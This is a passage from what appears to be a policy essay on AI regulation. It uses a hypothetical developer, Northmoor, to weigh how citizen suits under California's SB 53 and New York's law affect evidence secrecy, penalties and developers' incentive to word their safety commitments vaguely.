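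A related problem is that Northmoor's defense might reveal how its model could help someone make a weapon. Some proposals would keep comparable material within government. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers report confidentially to the government on their use of AI to automate AI research, and that the government publish only an annual aggregate report. A citizen suit could bring such material into a courtroom.

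The choice of penalty affects what evidence the court has to see. Under SB 53's severity test, the judge would want to know what the specialists might have found. If the law instead tied the penalty for a skipped test to the developer's gain, the judge would need sales figures, which are commercially sensitive but not dangerous. A gain-based penalty could also spare the group much of its $550,000 bill for experts and computing.

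Some cases, such as a claim that Northmoor lied about what its model can do, would still depend on dangerous details. The judge can seal the papers and limit who reads them, but court staff and both sides' lawyers and experts would have to see information that only a few people at the company had seen before. The only sure protection is to bar private suits of that kind, which would leave those false statements for the Attorney General to pursue.

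### Promises that nobody can break

Northmoor promised an outside biological test before every release. It could have written this instead:

> We consider outside evaluation of biological risks where appropriate.

That wording would still cover the use of outside assessors, as SB 53 requires. But Northmoor could hardly violate it, because the company itself would decide what was appropriate. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how loose wording can help a defendant, since OpenAI could rely on a reading that its "ambiguous" text allowed.

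Vaguer frameworks would undermine the main purpose of these laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. If so, an enforcement rule that makes developers less candid is a concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), discussing liability for AI agents, says that immunity in principle encourages companies to be fully open about their practices. Conversely, the threat of suits probably encourages them to reveal and promise less.

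Attorneys general can already sue companies over broken promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Citizen suits would strengthen that incentive. Suppose Northmoor thinks it has a 10% chance of accidentally breaking its testing promise, and expects the Attorney General to sue over 5% of such breaches. With a $1 million penalty, the promise costs it $5,000 on average. If citizens raise the chance of a suit to 30%, the average cost rises to $30,000. That is trivial for a company with $2 billion in revenue, but its lawyers will also consider the legal bills, the headlines and the internal emails that a suit might make public. Northmoor could avoid these risks by deleting the promise, and it would lose nothing by doing so unless customers or officials objected.

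The three designs differ in how much reason they give developers to word their frameworks vaguely. The Clean Water Act copy gives little, because a developer can usually fix a violation after receiving a notice letter. The state-court design gives the most, because one broken commitment can lead to a penalty that nothing the developer does later will remove. So the design that best deters violations may also do the most to discourage developers from making specific commitments.

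Existing law limits the retreat a little. California requires a developer that weakens its framework to publish and justify the change, so journalists and customers can compare the versions. New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", and a reviewer of the kind King describes could refuse to approve a framework that commits the developer to nothing. Until such reviewers exist, officials would have to make that judgment.

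A legislature could go further by requiring a short list of commitments, such as an outside test for biological risks before every release, and letting citizens enforce only those. Developers could not escape these requirements by wording their own commitments vaguely. Only the Attorney General could sue over promises a developer added voluntarily, so promising more would not expose the developer to more private suits.

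The drawback is that the Sacramento group could not sue over Northmoor's failure to run the biological test if the list left that test out, however clearly the company had promised to run it. The legislature would also have to choose the tests, and its choices could soon be out of date. New York could let its new office revise the list by rule, but California's law has no comparable rulemaker, so the legislature would have to create one or amend the list itself.
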